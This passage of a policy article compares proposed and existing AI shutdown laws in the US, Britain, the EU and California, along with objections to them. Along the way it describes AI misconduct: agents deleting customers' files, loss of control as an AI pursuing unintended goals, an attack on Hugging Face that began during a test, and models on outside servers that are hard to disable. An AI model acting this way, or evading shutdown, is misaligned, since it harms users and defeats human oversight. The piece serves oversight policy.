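The definition also affects how soon the government could act. Suppose each file that the imagined company's agents delete costs its owner $50. At 1,000 files a minute, the damage reaches $100 million after 33 hours. The department could act sooner if it found a loss of control, which the bill defines as the AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Lawyers could argue for a long time over whether agents with a faulty update are pursuing a goal.

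It is also uncertain whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the attack began during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so an attack on another company's live systems would seem not to count as red-teaming, but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined. The attack also involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines covered technology by development cost rather than release, so an unreleased model from a company that sells others may well be covered, though the wording is open to dispute.

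On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, just elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on January 3.

### The FRONTIER Act, Britain and the European Union

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on the same day by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covers the order in more detail than the Kill Switch Act but the switch in less. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's training, internal use or release if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, even before any harm occurs. The threshold is high, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals, and each would have to state the conditions for lifting it.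 The Kill Switch Act sets no time limit and no conditions for lifting an order.

However, the FRONTIER Act does not explicitly require developers to be able to carry out the order, and it has no procedure for verifying that they have carried it out. The two bills also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own orders the only federal means of suspending a developer's models over imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly referred to the Act. If Congress removed that conflict, the bills would complement each other. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors are still revising it. Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would preserve stricter state laws, but the revised text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast.

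In Britain, members of Parliament proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers take a last-resort power to shut down data centers, or AI systems inside them, in an emergency. A-Team Insight thought such a power could work for AI concentrated in British buildings. It warned that a shutdown could also stop trading, settlement and record-keeping systems in the same building, and that the order might reach only one part of a service whose control plane was abroad. The government had not endorsed the amendment, and its prospects look poor. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that by mid-September the government was rejecting calls for an AI kill switch.

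The EU already has a law, the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a stop button or something similar, and their technical documentation must assess the human oversight measures before the system goes on sale. Perez notes that no public authority may press the button. The company using the system must suspend it if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, while regulators can have systems restricted or recalled. The European Commission can also make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

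Article 15 of the same law mentions technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans," but only as one way to make a high-risk system robust against errors and faults. A provider could satisfy this with a second copy of the AI that takes over when the first one fails, which would make the system harder to stop. The article does not require a second way to stop the system. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

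Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use, for example by suspending the service. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to protect people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this would work in practice because no institution exists to organize it. None of the AI developers' safety frameworks in the survey provides for halting a running model.

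### California's demand for a demonstration

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to have a shutdown capability, among other duties, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. On September 18, 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to require a kill switch, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

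The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in mid-November and goes further than the federal bills on testing. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes "verified risk-containment protocols," which the state could order a company to use immediately.

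According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would prepare the shutdown protocols with their cloud providers. The protocols would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access, and independent technical bodies would test them periodically. Including the cloud providers matters because many developers rent their computers and don't control the power to them. The article acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as the last resort.

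The state's order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order when the danger has passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance. Developers would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, instead of the current 15 days.

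Of these American proposals, a periodic independent test comes closest to an industrial proof test. Its value depends heavily on details missing from the governor's summary, such as how often the test takes place and whether it has to cut power or can end with a command to a test model. A demonstration on a day the company chooses, with its best engineers in the room, would show that a stop is possible but little about how often one would fail.

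The recommendations have no legal force. Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on "real shutdown authority."

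| Rule | Must the company be able to stop the AI? | Who checks that the stop works, and when? | Redundancy and tests | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Homeland Security, after an order | None required | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Not explicitly | No procedure | None required | Introduced; sponsors revising it |
| British amendment | Ministers could order a shutdown | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations | Not endorsed; government rejects calls for a kill switch |
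| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | The provider assesses its oversight measures before sale | Redundancy optional, and not specific to the stop | Law, with high-risk duties postponed |
| California's recommendations | Yes | Independent bodies, before an emergency | Periodic tests | Legislation drafted |

### Objections to government shutdown powers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, doubts that officials could use such a power in time. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to solve a cyber intrusion immediately with a bill like Lieu's, and more likely to misuse the power or create unforeseen problems. The Hugging Face attack supports his doubt about speed, since over a week passed before anyone knew who should receive such an order.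 But his objection applies only to the government's power to order a shutdown. Requiring companies to maintain a working switch would still help them, however slow the government was.

An official can also be a single point of failure. Under the Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary acts through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. If each of the four needs half an hour and they act one after another, the order takes two hours. In that time, the imagined company's agents delete 120,000 files. The company should therefore never wait for an order, and the government's power makes more sense as a backup for when a company refuses to act.

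Thierer also predicts "a sort of false baseline of safety," in which companies meet the government's minimum instead of competing to exceed it. This is a fair criticism of the bill as written, because almost any switch would meet the minimum. The criticism is weaker against a law that required tests, because a company that passed them would at least know that its breakers opened.

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not settled who can order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it is justified. The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how much those details matter. According to Perez, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

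A mistaken shutdown order has the same effect as a spurious trip, except that the company cannot reset it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the department has five days to answer. If the department doesn't answer, the request is refused. The order stays in force during this time, so an error could keep a service down for a week before the company reached a court. California's recommendations handle this better, because a developer could seek a temporary injunction and officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed.

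### Planning for a stop that fails

Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* that the law should treat the failure of a stop as normal, as engineers do with other complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. He borrows the structure of climate policy, which tries both to limit warming and to prepare for whatever warming still occurs. His first layer of rules would make a stop more likely to succeed. Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where that is possible, and a public authority could order a stop at the infrastructure level. The second layer, including redundant channels and fallbacks that do not depend on AI, would limit the harm when a stop comes too late, halts only part of the system or fails entirely.

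One of his scenarios shows why a manual control belongs among those channels. An agent that runs a connected oven lets it overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. She can see the danger but lacks the permissions to stop the oven. A knob on the oven would solve this, as a hand-operated breaker does for a server. Software shutdown systems have also been attacked. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

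A technician can open a breaker by hand, but no single manual control can cut off an agent that holds credentials at a hundred other companies. The nearest equivalent is to let each customer cut off the agent's access to its own systems, for example with a button in its email settings that works without the AI company's help.

In another scenario, an AI that allocates electricity shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Stopping the AI does not restart the plants, which take days to recover, and people need water in the meantime. A similar shutdown has already happened without AI, when a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

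To plan for a failed stop, the imagined company assumes that the command never reaches Osaka and asks what its customers would lose. If they keep hourly backups in storage where the agents have no permission to delete anything, they lose at most an hour of work on each file, however long the agents run. The backups should not use the company's own login service, and someone should try restoring a few files every month.
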